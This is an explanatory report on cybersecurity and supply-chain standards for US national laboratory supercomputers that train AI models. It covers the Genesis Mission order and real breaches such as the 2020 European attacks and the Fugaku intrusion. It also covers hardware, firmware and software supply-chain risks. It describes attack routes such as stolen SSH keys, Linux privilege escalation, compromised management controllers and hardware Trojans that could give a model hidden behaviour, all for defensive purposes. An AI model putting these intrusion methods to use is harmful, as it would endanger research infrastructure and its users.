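# Supply chain and cybersecurity standards for AI research infrastructure and national laboratory computing

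## What is being protected, and who runs it?

A national laboratory is a research site that a government owns, and some of these laboratories hold the largest supercomputers in the world. A supercomputer links thousands of processors to work on one problem together, which is called high-performance computing (HPC). For decades, scientists used these machines mainly to simulate things such as the climate or nuclear explosions. Today they also use them to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, often in partnership with private companies. Cybersecurity standards set out how a laboratory should keep intruders away from its computers, data and models. Supply chain standards aim to prevent the same harm from chips, programs and services that arrive already compromised or counterfeit, or that are open to hostile influence through the companies that make or provide them.

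The US Department of Energy (DOE) is the main case here. According to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026), DOE laboratories house the machines ranked second to fourth in the November 2026 edition of the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers: El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore in California, Frontier at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Aurora at Argonne in Illinois. First place went to LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen that reached 2.198 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second).

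### The laboratories and their contractors

DOE has 17 national laboratories. Ten belong to its Office of Science, which funds basic research. Three more (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a separately organised agency inside DOE that looks after the nuclear weapons stockpile. The government owns all 17 sites but runs only one itself, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, as Anderson points out in *The NETL Unique Advantage of Being a Government-Owned, Government-Operated Laboratory*. Universities, companies and consortia run the other 16.

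Contractors usually run the national laboratories under a management and operating (M&O) contract. The model dates from the Manhattan Project, when the army needed to recruit leading scientists quickly, and Congress carried it over into peacetime with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. According to the DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*, the government sets the research objectives and keeps the controls it needs over security, safety and spending, while the contractor handles daily operations. UT-Battelle manages Oak Ridge. UChicago Argonne continues to run Argonne under a five-year contract that took effect on 1 October 2026, according to *Energy Department Signs Contract to Extend Management of Argonne National Laboratory* (Bennet, 2026).

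The Department of Energy's *Office of Laboratory Policy* defends the model on the grounds that contractors attract scientists who would probably not work for a government laboratory, and that the department can change the contractor without breaking up the laboratory. Contractor fees average less than 1% of operating budgets at the Office of Science laboratories. But the model complicates security. The system administrator with the most powerful account at Oak Ridge works for UT-Battelle and is not a civil servant, so a federal rule addressed to agencies applies to that person only through the contract.

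DOE has recently given its contractors more discretion. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Department of Energy* (2026) that the Office of Science had delegated approval decisions on 20 projects to the directors of nine laboratories, who are contractor employees. GAO also warned that dropping some independent reviews could delay the discovery of problems. Those findings concern construction and major equipment, not cybersecurity, but DOE's broader rules are moving in a similar direction. In August 2026, DOE revised the laboratories' operating directives to streamline oversight, as Edwards (2026) reported in *DOE Updates National Lab Operating Directives*.

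### Open and classified machines

Much of a machine's security depends on whether it does open or classified work. Frontier, Aurora and Perlmutter (at Lawrence Berkeley, in California) are open-science machines. Researchers from universities, companies and other laboratories apply for time on them, and most intend to publish their findings. Several more, including Doudna, Discovery, Equinox and Solstice, are on the way or newly running, according to a timeline the DOE Office of Science (2026) published in March. El Capitan, by contrast, runs classified simulations for the weapons programme, and only people with a security clearance may use it. Livermore has a smaller companion machine, Tuolumne, for open science.

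The law treats the two kinds differently. Every classified DOE system is a national security system, subject to separate, stricter rules. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes security guidelines for other federal systems. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) notes that these guidelines apply to national security systems only if the officials responsible for those systems expressly approve.

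Open systems can hold sensitive material. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which runs Frontier, allows users to bring export-controlled software and data, which US law restricts from going abroad, onto the machine. Open and classified systems also share suppliers. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) built both Frontier and El Capitan, and NNSA (2026) announced in July that HPE would build two machines for Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, around NVIDIA processors, with full deployment expected in 2027 and 2028. A flaw in a component that such machines share could therefore affect both open and classified systems.

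### The four zones of a supercomputer

Every supercomputer is somewhat different, which makes it hard for laboratories to compare security practices. To address this, Guo and colleagues, including staff from Los Alamos, Sandia and Oak Ridge, divided the typical machine into four zones, each with its own function and access rules.

The access zone holds the login nodes (a node is one computer within the larger machine), web portals and the nodes that move data in and out. Ordinary users and administrators both enter here, and it is the only zone that connects directly to outside networks. A conventional firewall would slow large scientific transfers, so sites often put the transfer nodes in a "Science DMZ", a network segment that relies on other safeguards.

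The researcher submits a job from a login node. The job consists of a program and a request for a number of nodes for a number of hours. It goes to the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to nodes and sets when they run. The scheduler sits in the management zone, together with the logs and the tools that configure the rest of the machine. Users can send commands to the scheduler, but only authorised administrators can log in to the management zone. They first log in to the access zone and then pass a further check, for instance at a bastion host, a single gateway computer that controls entry. Often only an even smaller group may use the configuration tools, because these set up the nodes across the whole machine.

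The scheduler then sends the program to the high-performance computing zone, where anywhere from a few compute nodes to tens of thousands share a very fast network. Many of the nodes have graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training. Users generally do not access this zone directly, and programs from many projects may be running there at the same time.

While it runs, the program reads and writes files in the data storage zone, which can hold petabytes to exabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Users can also reach their own files from outside, through the access zone. The operating system on each connected node checks who may open which file. Guo and colleagues therefore advise against connecting the storage to any computer outside the security boundary, because whoever controlled that computer would control all the files. They add that sites cannot effectively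 separate administrators' powers over storage from their powers over the computing it serves.

### What there is to lose

At Oak Ridge, the Orion storage system serves two machines, Frontier and Lux. Lux, the newer one, is an AI supercomputer with more than 4,000 GPUs that entered service in 2026. According to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, a team with time on both can write data from Frontier to Orion and then train a model on that data with Lux. A team that did this to look for a new alloy would end up with training data (the simulations), model weights (the learned numbers that make up the trained model) and research results (the alloys the model recommends). It would also depend on both machines being available and giving correct answers. Security specialists sort what can go wrong into three categories: confidentiality, integrity and availability.

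Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something. It matters most obviously for the weights, since anyone who copies the file has the model without having to train it. Training data can be just as sensitive because it may include patients' health records, a company's trade secrets or export-controlled designs. Even file names and dates can reveal what a project is about.

Integrity means that nobody has altered the data or the software without permission. If someone changed a small part of the alloy simulations, the model on Lux would learn the error, which would then affect its recommendations. A corrupted result can reach a publication or an engineering decision before anyone suspects it, whereas an outage is hard to miss and theft of a secret leaves the science intact. Even when integrity is preserved, a programming mistake or a failing chip can make the output wrong,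 and security standards cover only part of that problem.

Availability means that authorised users can use the machine and the files when they need them. Lux offers 3.5 million node-hours a year (a node-hour is one node working for one hour), so each day offline loses roughly 9,600. Losing files may be worse, because a malicious or careless deletion can be permanent. Guo and colleagues observe that HPC sites often have too much user data to back up by default and leave users to keep their own copies. Orion alone holds over 600 petabytes.

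The balance among these depends on the work. A university group that will publish everything may care little about confidentiality but a great deal about integrity. A company that pays to train a commercial model on Lux will want to keep its weights confidential. Weapons designers need both confidentiality and integrity. A single set of rules for a shared machine has to serve users with different priorities.

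### Executive Order 14363 and the Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14363, which launched the Genesis Mission, a national effort to speed up scientific research with AI. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares the effort in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. It puts the Secretary of Energy in charge of building an American Science and Security Platform, which is to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers with secure cloud computing, scientific datasets, automated laboratories, AI agents and foundation models (large models that researchers can adapt to many tasks). The order gave the Secretary 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to seek to demonstrate a first working version.

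Three provisions deal most directly with security. Section 3(b) requires the Secretary to ensure that the Platform meets security requirements suited to its mission, including "applicable classification, supply chain security, and Federal cybersecurity standards and best practices". Section 5(c)(iii) deals with collaborators from outside the federal government who use the Mission's datasets, models and computers. The Secretary must set "uniform and stringent" standards for their cybersecurity and for how they obtain and handle data. Section 5(c)(iv) requires procedures to ensure the "highest standards of vetting and authorization" for everyone who seeks access.

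The order names no specific standard, so a company reading it cannot tell what it would have to do. There were sensible reasons for this: DOE already had a large body of rules, and an order that cited a particular edition would soon be out of date. Section 5(c) also sets no deadline for the uniform standards, although the Secretary had only 90 days to list the available computers. The annual report to the President must cover the Platform's status, users, research and partnerships, but it need not cover security. Outside collaborators face "stringent" standards, while other agencies that contribute data and infrastructure are only "encouraged" to adopt suitable security measures. Those agencies have legal duties of their own, so the gap is probably smaller in practice than the order's wording suggests.

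The Mission has grown fast. *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), the Department of Energy's fact sheet for the first anniversary, reports 297 research projects across 369 institutions, 20 participating federal agencies, and $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing resources secured from partners. (The department's recent pages mostly use "super intelligence", or SI, where the order uses AI.) A separate department page lists more than sixty partner organisations, including the chip makers AMD, Intel and NVIDIA, the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and the AI developers OpenAI and xAI. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a shared cloud environment called the American Science Cloud connects computing, experiments and data across all 17 laboratories. This is convenient for scientists, but it also means that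 a weakness at one site could affect others.

Some partners do more than sell equipment. AMD supplies Lux, a federal machine, and is paying part of its cost, an arrangement that Gina Tourassi, who heads computing at Oak Ridge, described to GovCIO Media & Research as a "true co-investment model". Half of the machine's time goes to the Genesis Mission. The other half is for paid use by public and private partners, and AMD uses some of it for its own development and testing. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) describes the lab's plans for a much larger centre, with 100,000 GPUs (about 25 times as many as Lux), NVIDIA as an anchor partner and mostly private funding.

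### Controls, baselines and overlays

The cybersecurity standards that the order leaves unnamed are mostly lists of controls, which are specific safeguards. Two-factor login, for example, requires a user to supply a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a small device. NIST keeps a large catalogue of controls, Special Publication 800-53, and gives each one an identifier. Two-factor login falls under IA-2, which covers identifying and authenticating an organisation's own users.

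An agency chooses controls from the catalogue according to how much harm would follow if a system lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability. It rates that impact as low, moderate or high, and each level has a baseline, the set of controls that systems at that level must have. Two-factor login is in all three baselines, but the high baseline contains many more controls than the low one.

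Baselines were written largely for ordinary office systems and don't fit supercomputers well. An overlay is a published adjustment of a baseline for one kind of system. An overlay for supercomputers could require two-factor login when a person enters the access zone and again when an administrator moves on to the management zone. It could exempt traffic between compute nodes, because a job may start on thousands of nodes when nobody is present to type a code.

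The choice of baseline determines what work users can do on a system such as Lux. Lux runs under what the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility calls "DOE Moderate" controls, the same level as Frontier, which allows export-controlled work. It cannot be used for patients' health records or data under the arms-export rules known as ITAR until the facility adds a stricter set of controls, "DOE Moderate-Enhanced". Some risk remains even with every control in place, and a named official must accept it in writing before a system may run.

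## Who attacks research computing, and how do they get in?

An official who accepts that remaining risk needs some idea of who might attack the machine, what they want and how they could get in. Security specialists call this a threat model. For research computing, it usually covers foreign states, criminals, insiders and careless users.

### Four kinds of threat

Foreign states mainly want secrets, since copying a laboratory's weapons designs or model weights could save them years of work. They might also want to disable a machine during a crisis or quietly corrupt its results. State-backed hackers can spend months on one target. The most capable can use flaws that nobody else has discovered, or break into a supplier to reach its customers, but they also use simple methods where those work.

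Criminals attack research computing for money. Some encrypt an organisation's files and demand a ransom to unlock them. Guo and colleagues advise supercomputing centres to plan specifically for this. A centre without a backup of its users' data would find it hard to refuse the demand. Others steal computing time, usually to mine cryptocurrency, which means earning digital coins by doing huge amounts of calculation. A supercomputer suits them because someone else pays for the electricity. Criminals generally have less time and money than state hackers and are more likely to move on to an easier target.

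Insiders already have accounts, and a few have administrator privileges. A malicious insider can upload harmful code without stealing a password, so stronger login checks do little to help. The main defences are limiting what each account can do and keeping good logs.

Careless users only want to get their work done. They download infected code, delete the wrong directory or fail to protect the file that lets them log in, and an AI agent working for a user could do the same. These mistakes cause harm directly and also make an outside attacker's job much easier.

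### Threats in each zone

The access zone faces the internet. Attackers can flood it with traffic, guess passwords or take over a user's open session. Web portals may also have a wrong setting that exposes too much, or allow code injection, where an attacker enters commands in place of ordinary text. Because users share the login nodes, they can see each other's commands and job submissions. Guo and colleagues recommend multi-factor login here and note that these nodes resemble ordinary office servers, so standard security tools are available for them.

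An intruder could do the most damage in the management zone, where the software acts on behalf of every user. The scheduler, for instance, has to start programs under other people's names, and whoever takes it over gains that power. Nearly all supercomputers run Linux, where an account called "root" has full control of a computer. Guo and colleagues warn that root access on one compute node may amount to root access on all of them, depending on how a site has set up its machine. A privilege escalation flaw, which lets an ordinary user become root, could expose every user's files on a supercomputer, compared with perhaps one person's on a laptop.

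In the high-performance computing zone, the main worry is that programs from different projects share the same hardware. One user may be able to infer another's data from side effects such as timing (a side-channel attack), or find data that an earlier job left in a GPU's memory. Sites can clear the GPUs and reboot nodes between jobs, but this takes time that would otherwise go to research. The fast network creates another weakness because it lets nodes read one another's memory directly, bypassing the kernel (the core of the operating system) and its protections. A badly written program or a wrong setting can also bring down the whole system without any attacker being involved.

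In the data storage zone, an attacker could delete files, corrupt them or add false data. Investigators might then struggle to work out what happened, because the file system may be too large to copy for forensic examination.

Some threats affect all four zones. An attack on the power, cooling or water supply could stop the whole computer, and few centres can afford a spare machine. Many parts come from only a few manufacturers, so a laboratory that distrusts one of them may have no good alternative.

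### Why supercomputers are hard to defend

A supercomputing centre exists to let outsiders run programs they wrote themselves, whereas an office can give its staff identical laptops and block any program the IT department has not approved. Many of the programs outsiders bring rely on long chains of other people's code. Guo and colleagues give the example of rminer, a data-mining package with 150 software dependencies. Scientists do not routinely publish security flaws in their own code, and they tend to fix performance problems first.

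Research machines are also connected through the users they share. *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (Davenport, 2026) explains that British researchers start on their university's machine and work up to regional and national ones, and heavy users collect accounts on as many as they can. A centre that protects its own login nodes well may therefore still be exposed through a user's laptop or another university's machine.

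Long jobs make it hard to install security updates, known as patches. Balena, the University of Bath's supercomputer in 2020, allowed jobs to run for up to a week. Before a full update, staff had to stop new jobs from starting and wait for the old ones to finish, which could take a week or more, so they did this only about once a year. Davenport, who was the academic lead for computing there, concedes that this had drawbacks but says it was hard to do otherwise.

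The need for performance also limits monitoring. Most malware scanners were built for a single computer, so they are too slow for storage systems with petabytes of data, and they can slow down running jobs. Security vendors often have little experience of supercomputers, so centres write their own tools, which may contain new flaws. Guo and colleagues observe that users may value security only if it does not noticeably slow their research. A centre that ranks its machine by speed and fills every hour with jobs has much the same incentive to put speed ahead of security.

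### The 2020 attacks on European supercomputers

On 11 May 2020, the team running ARCHER, Britain's main academic supercomputer, closed it to users because of a "security exploitation" on its login nodes, according to SecurityWeek's *Access to UK Supercomputer Suspended Following Cyberattack* (2020). Running and queued jobs continued. In Germany, the Jülich research centre shut down three systems and the Technical University in Dresden its Taurus machine, as TechRadar's *Hackers turn supercomputers into cryptocurrency mining rigs* reported. The Swiss national centre, CSCS, suspended outside access.

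The attackers got in with stolen login details for SSH, which most researchers use to connect to remote computers. SSH can use a pair of keys instead of a password. The user puts the public key on the supercomputer and keeps the private key in a file on another computer. Anyone who copies the private key can log in as that user, unless a passphrase protects it. Researchers often keep keys on one supercomputer to move data to another. The security team at EGI, a federation of research computing centres, described an attacker "hopping from one victim to another" with stolen credentials, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

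Davenport led the response at Bath. On 12 May, his team found that intruders had entered Balena in this way, and the next afternoon they took it offline. Another affected centre sent details of two hidden files that its intruder had left behind. One gave the intruder root access, and the other was probably a toolkit for altering logs. Balena returned to service on 22 May, after staff had updated its software and made its users change their passwords. Davenport chose not to make all 25,000 people at the university change theirs, partly because students were about to sit online exams.

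ARCHER's operators responded by replacing every password and SSH key. Isambard, a regional machine, went offline even though staff had found no evidence of a break-in, according to HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020). It kept processing jobs for a while before patching began.

There is good evidence for the stolen keys and the shutdowns, but much less for the motive. EGI's team said the attackers wanted processors for mining cryptocurrency, but it based this on two incidents that "may or may not be correlated", as SecurityWeek reported. EGI (2020) later said that mining malware had affected the victims only "in some instances". The University of Edinburgh, which hosted ARCHER, called reports of mining there incorrect and said it had found no evidence of harm to research or personal data, according to The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020). Davenport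 suspects the mining may have been camouflage. His team at Bath could not tell whether the intruders there had taken anything.

It is also unclear how the intruders gained root access. Davenport's team reopened Balena without knowing, and he wrote in June 2026 that people outside classified circles still did not know. He criticized how slowly the warnings spread. News of the attacks went from Jülich to Cray in Germany, then to Cray's British arm, and then to the operators of ARCHER, which Cray had built. The University of Bath's mail system marked the team's own messages about the incident as spam.

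### Intrusions at the Department of Energy

The publicly known intrusions at DOE mostly involved ordinary business software. In December 2020, *Hackers accessed systems at the National Nuclear Security Administration* (Henriquez, 2020) relayed media reports of a breach at DOE and NNSA. The breach was part of a much larger operation against customers of SolarWinds, a company that sells network-management software. The attackers had hidden malicious code in the company's updates, which customers then installed. The US government later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. DOE said at the time that the code had reached only its business networks.

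Idaho National Laboratory, which specialises in nuclear energy, discovered a separate intrusion in 2020. Little public information about it is available. Rankiteo's *Idaho National Lab Cyber Breach Accelerates Shift to Zero Trust*, a short second-hand summary of a conference talk by the laboratory's security chief, links the intrusion to APT41, a hacking group with ties to China. According to the summary, the laboratory detected the breach within 24 hours and found that some security tools on its internet-facing systems had been switched off. The talk took place at an event run by Zscaler, a company that sells the kind of security the laboratory adopted afterwards, which is a reason to treat the details with some caution.

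The same laboratory had personal data stolen in November 2023. This time the hackers broke into a human resources system that Oracle hosted outside the laboratory and that the government had approved for federal use, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *November 2023 data breach update* (2023). The Record reported that the breach affected 45,047 current and former employees, spouses and dependents. The laboratory said its own network was unaffected.

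In July 2025, hackers exploited a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents, to attack hundreds of organisations, including NNSA. The flaw was a zero-day, meaning that attackers were exploiting it before Microsoft had a fix ready. DOE said the attack had affected "a very small number of systems" from 18 July and that staff were restoring them, according to *Microsoft SharePoint vulnerability impacts U.S. nuclear agency systems* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025) reported that, according to an unnamed source who spoke to Bloomberg, the hackers were not known to have obtained any sensitive or classified information. The report came only five days after the attack, so investigators may not have known its full extent.

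It is less certain who broke into NNSA than some headlines suggested. *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says* (Salem, 2025) reports that Microsoft named three Chinese groups that had been exploiting SharePoint flaws since as early as 7 July, but was still investigating whether others had also used the flaws. The evidence shows that Chinese groups took part in the wider campaign, but it does not establish that one of them entered NNSA's systems.

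None of these accounts describes an intruder reaching a DOE supercomputer. Business systems still matter because they hold the names, contact details and documents of the people who run the machines, which an attacker could use to prepare a more targeted attack.

### Breaches in 2026

In March 2026, the University of Tokyo disclosed that someone had broken into a laboratory's research server. According to AcademicJobs, the attackers compromised an outside server that a research partner used, stole credentials from it, and used them to log in. In late May, an attack affected parts of Lengau, South Africa's national supercomputer. *Cause of breach on SA's supercomputer revealed* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that the country's science minister blamed vulnerabilities in the ageing system, which had some components that manufacturers no longer fully supported.

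The most serious case came in November at RIKEN, a Japanese research institute. RIKEN runs Fugaku, the world's fastest supercomputer from 2020 to 2022, and RIKYU, a newer machine for AI research. ServerNews' *Японский суперкомпьютер Fugaku взломали через страницу мониторинга* (2026) dates the attack to 10–13 November. *Japan Shuts Down Fugaku Supercomputer After Cyberattack* (Jungco, 2026) reports that the intruders entered through a public web page that displayed Fugaku's operating status. From there, they moved into the internal network that staff use to operate the machine. By 14 November, RIKEN knew the intruders had taken a key that gave administrator access to Fugaku's servers, and it shut the machine down at 4:30 that morning.

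Most of the detail comes from two notices RIKEN issued that month, which the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarised in *富岳不正アクセス、住所や電話番号も漏えい前提に 理研が第2報、外部接続の鍵430件* (2026). RIKEN found signs that the intruders had accessed the names, addresses, phone numbers and other details of 4,222 Fugaku users. They may also have taken the names and email addresses of up to 375 RIKYU users. They took 430 SSH keys and similar credentials from users' personal directories, all for supercomputers and cloud services elsewhere. Of these, 233 had no passphrase, so anyone with the file could use them immediately. RIKEN found evidence that the intruders had tried some of the credentials on other systems.

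The attackers used much the same method in 2020. On the day the news broke, Kyoto University decided to turn on multi-factor login for its own supercomputer, so that a stolen key would no longer be enough to log in, according to 凤凰网's *日本顶级超算“富岳”遭入侵，4597人信息或遭泄露* (2026), a Chinese summary of Nikkei Asia's reporting. RIKEN asked users to cancel and replace any keys stored on Fugaku. It will decide when to restart the machine after it has rebuilt the affected servers and separated its public services from the management network.

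RIKEN has not said which software flaw the intruders used, which outside systems they tried to enter or whether they did any damage there. Its first notice listed users' research files among the data the intruders may have taken, but RIKEN had no specific evidence that research results had leaked.

RIKEN had some warning before the attack. JETRO's *Update of security-related systems (such as operating systems) of the supercomputer Fugaku* (2026) shows that in April RIKEN published a notice about buying an update for Fugaku's security-related software, including operating systems. On 5 November, the Japanese government urged organisations to check what they were exposing to the internet. It is unclear whether RIKEN had installed the update by the time of the attack, or whether it would have helped. Lack of money may have been part of the problem. Electricity, utilities and other running costs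 take about 13 billion yen of Fugaku's 14 billion yen annual operating budget, and RIKEN acknowledged that its spending on security was small by comparison.

### How the real attacks compare with the threat model

The Fugaku attack fits the analysis by Guo and colleagues fairly well. They list web servers among the weak points of the access zone and recommend giving the management zone a separate network. At Fugaku, a public page gave intruders a way into the network that ran the machine.

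The analysis is less helpful on how attacks spread between centres. It lists password guessing and brute-force login attempts as threats to the access zone, but the attackers in Europe and Tokyo didn't need to guess because they had real credentials from elsewhere. Multi-factor login is probably the best single defence against this. Careful key management also helps, but a centre has limited control over users' keys. Davenport points out that an administrator can see a user's public key but cannot tell whether the private key has a passphrase or which computer it is on.

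Most of the DOE incidents occurred outside the four zones, in document storage, human resources and network management. The analysis covers only supercomputers, so this is not a flaw in it, but a laboratory that followed it closely and neglected its office systems would have missed every DOE intrusion described above.

Some threats that Guo and colleagues take seriously do not appear in these public incidents, such as one user reading another's data through a side channel or an attacker secretly changing scientific results. These attacks could still be happening without becoming public. A theft of personal data often triggers a legal duty to notify people, which is how the number affected in Idaho became public, but a slightly altered simulation might never be discovered, especially if the intruder also altered the logs.

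### More flaws, found faster

More than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had entered the public record in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to figures from the security firm VulnCheck (Clubic, 2026, *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

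Although the percentage is steady, it implies roughly 1,400 exploited flaws so far in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025 if the share was the same. It also means that a centre can ignore most new flaws for a while, provided it can identify the few that matter. For supercomputers, privilege escalation flaws in Linux are among the most important.

Three of these flaws became public in about two weeks in the spring of 2026. The first, Copy Fail, affected most versions of Linux released since 2017. According to UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)*, Linux's security team learned of it on 23 March and the developers had a fix by 1 April. The flaw became public on 29 April, and within 24 hours anyone could download a working program that exploited it. The second, Dirty Frag, became public on 7 May. OSG's *ZERODAY Important Linux Dirty Frag, CopyFail2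 Local Privilege Escalation (LPE) Vulnerabilities* (2026) warned American research sites that there was no patch, apparently because the kernel's developers had learned of the flaw at the same time as everyone else. EGI issued an alert about the third on 13 May.

Copy Fail had a severity score of 7.8 out of 10, which counts as "high", but EGI's *CRITICAL risk Linux kernel vulnerability* (2026) put it in the top category, "critical". The higher rating makes sense for research computing. To exploit such a flaw, an attacker must first get onto the machine as an ordinary user. That is difficult at a company that gives accounts only to its staff, but a supercomputing centre gives them to hundreds or thousands of outside researchers, and the attacks in Europe and Japan showed how easily attackers can get hold of those accounts.

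EGI told its sites to patch their systems, apply a temporary fix or switch off the affected services. They had about two weeks for Copy Fail and eight days for each of the others, and sites that failed to act risked suspension. The UT HPC Center in Estonia found that the temporary fix for Copy Fail did not work on two common versions of Linux, whose makers had not yet released patches. Heidelberg University disabled the login nodes of its Helix supercomputer on 30 April and restored service that afternoon. Hamburg's technical university kept its machine closed until 18 May, when a patch arrived for the version of Linux it used, according to TUHH's *Linux pools and HPC have been shut down* (2026).

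A machine patched only during scheduled maintenance cannot meet deadlines like these. On Balena's yearly cycle, a flaw that appeared at a random time would have gone unpatched for six months on average. Stopping the whole machine for every serious flaw would also lose a lot of computing time, since three one-day closures in a month would take almost 29,000 node-hours from Lux.

Centres can also take partial measures. They can close the login nodes while existing jobs continue, as ARCHER did in 2020, which keeps new intruders out but doesn't stop a malicious job already in the queue. They can also update compute nodes in groups as jobs finish, although this leaves some nodes vulnerable for days. Bath's replacement for Balena has two sets of head nodes (the computers that users log in to and that control the rest), so staff can update one set while the other stays in service. Some urgent fixes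 cause little disruption. In February 2026, the operators of ARCHER2, the successor to ARCHER, scheduled a high-priority security update for a three-hour window and expected a low risk to running jobs, according to ARCHER2 (2026). Kernel flaws are harder to patch without disruption because the fix usually takes effect only after a reboot, which ends any job running on the node.

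## How can hardware, software or an AI model arrive already compromised?

Installing updates promptly helps only if nobody has tampered with them. The SolarWinds attackers hid their code in software updates, so customers who kept their software current installed it. A laboratory has the same problem with the processors, scientific packages and AI models it buys or downloads, because it cannot fully examine most of them itself.

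Definitions of supply chain risk differ. A contract clause in the Department of Energy's *Chief Information Officer's Supply Chain Risk Management Program* (2021) covers only hostile acts, such as sabotage or inserting an unwanted function. NIST's guide to supply chain risk, Special Publication 800-161 (2025), also includes poor-quality products and natural disasters. The wider definition probably suits research computing better, since several of the worst known flaws came from honest mistakes by reputable suppliers.

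*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), by two researchers at Sandia, one of the three weapons laboratories, examines how these risks apply to AI hardware, run-time environments, software, data and trained models. It collects other people's cases and experiments and adds some of the researchers' own experience. Academic research on attacking AI mostly concerns mathematical tricks, such as adding faint noise to a picture so that a model mistakes a school bus for an ostrich. Smith and Ingram argue that an attacker who already has access to the system will often find it easier to tamper with the software or hardware around the model. The attacker may only want to slow the system down, flood it with false alarms or make its answers slightly worse, rather than steal files, which is the more usual aim.

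### Chips and boards

A server passes through chip designers, factories, assemblers, distributors and shippers before it reaches a laboratory. Any of them could substitute a counterfeit part, and the usual motive is money. NIST gives the example of a contractor that relabels products from an unvetted supplier. The customer then has a critical component it cannot trust and no reliable source of replacements.

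A hardware Trojan is a hidden circuit that someone deliberately adds to a chip. According to research cited by Smith and Ingram, a Trojan in a GPU could corrupt a model, give it a hidden behaviour or leak information from it. They do not describe anyone using one against an AI system. Physical access to finished hardware is a more proven risk. In 2021, Zhu and colleagues showed that an attacker could copy an entire neural network by tapping the unencrypted link between a GPU and the rest of the computer.

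Laboratories can take some precautions before delivery. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SR-05* lists buying methods that include hiding a component's purpose, making "blind" purchases and requiring tamper-evident packaging. NIST also suggests switching delivery companies or routes at random. These methods make it harder to target one laboratory's order, though the destination of several thousand GPUs would be hard to disguise.

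After delivery, staff can inspect parts for wrong markings or signs of reuse and compare them with genuine ones. *SR-4 Provenance*, an unofficial copy of NIST's text, mentions more technical methods. One uses physically unclonable functions, tiny manufacturing differences that work like a chip's fingerprint. Another, side-channel analysis, measures properties such as power use to see whether a chip behaves as it should. Laboratories need to keep checking parts after a supercomputer opens, because it receives replacements throughout its life.

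Inspection works best against counterfeits. If someone added a Trojan to the original design, the "genuine" part that inspectors use for comparison would contain it too. Few laboratories could examine every chip in a machine the size of Lux, and NIST advises them to concentrate on critical components.

### Firmware and management controllers

Firmware is software stored on a piece of hardware to start and control it. Most servers contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the motherboard. TechRadar's *Experts warn Supermicro motherboards can be infected with "unremovable" new malware* (2025) explains that administrators use it to maintain servers remotely, even when the servers are off. Remote maintenance is very useful on a machine with thousands of nodes, but an intruder who controls the BMC operates below the operating system, so reinstalling Linux would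 not remove them.

Attackers have already exploited a flaw of this kind in BMC firmware that AMI makes and several server companies use. CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities under active attack in June 2025. The flaw let an attacker skip the login and had the maximum severity score of 10. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Warns AMI BMC Vulnerability Exploited in the Wild*, it affected products from HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo, and an attacker could use it to alter firmware or damage the motherboard. AMI had released a patch in March. HPE also built Frontier and El Capitan, but that does not show that either machine had the flaw.

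The main check on firmware is a digital signature. The manufacturer signs each release with a private key, and the controller uses the matching public key to confirm that nobody has changed the file since. If the check fails, the controller should refuse to install the file.

Supermicro, a large server maker, took three attempts to get this check right. A flaw that let altered firmware pass became public in January 2025. Researchers at the security company Binarly got around the first fix and then the second, and Supermicro released a third in January 2026. Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, explains that the weakness was in how the controller decided which parts of a file the signature had to cover, not in the cryptography. Ivanov tested the third fix and concluded that it worked, but noticed that Supermicro was still signing with the same keys as before. Binarly sells firmware scanning,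 so it benefits from publicising such flaws, though Supermicro confirmed the ones Binarly reported.

A valid signature shows only who released the firmware. The AMI flaw was in the company's genuine product, and Anthropic and Google found another flaw in the genuine code of EDK II, an open-source code base that many manufacturers use for server firmware. That flaw had gone unnoticed for 18 years, according to *Anthropic AI Uncovers Critical Server Firmware Bug Missed for 18 Years* (Abdullahi, 2026). It puts at risk servers that start up over a network, as the compute nodes of many supercomputers do. A shared code base also slows repair, because customers have to track the fix for each server model they own.

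More of these flaws are likely to appear. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reported in August 2026 that the security company runZero had found more than a dozen new flaws in controllers from HPE, Dell, Lenovo, Supermicro, Huawei and others. runZero's scans also found 86,000 controllers that anyone could reach from the internet. A laboratory can't inspect all this code, but it can keep its controllers on a separate management network, as Guo and colleagues recommend.

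### Device attestation

A signature check happens when someone installs firmware, while attestation is a way to find out later what a device is running. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how attestation works on NVIDIA GPUs that support confidential computing, a mode that protects data from other software on the same server.

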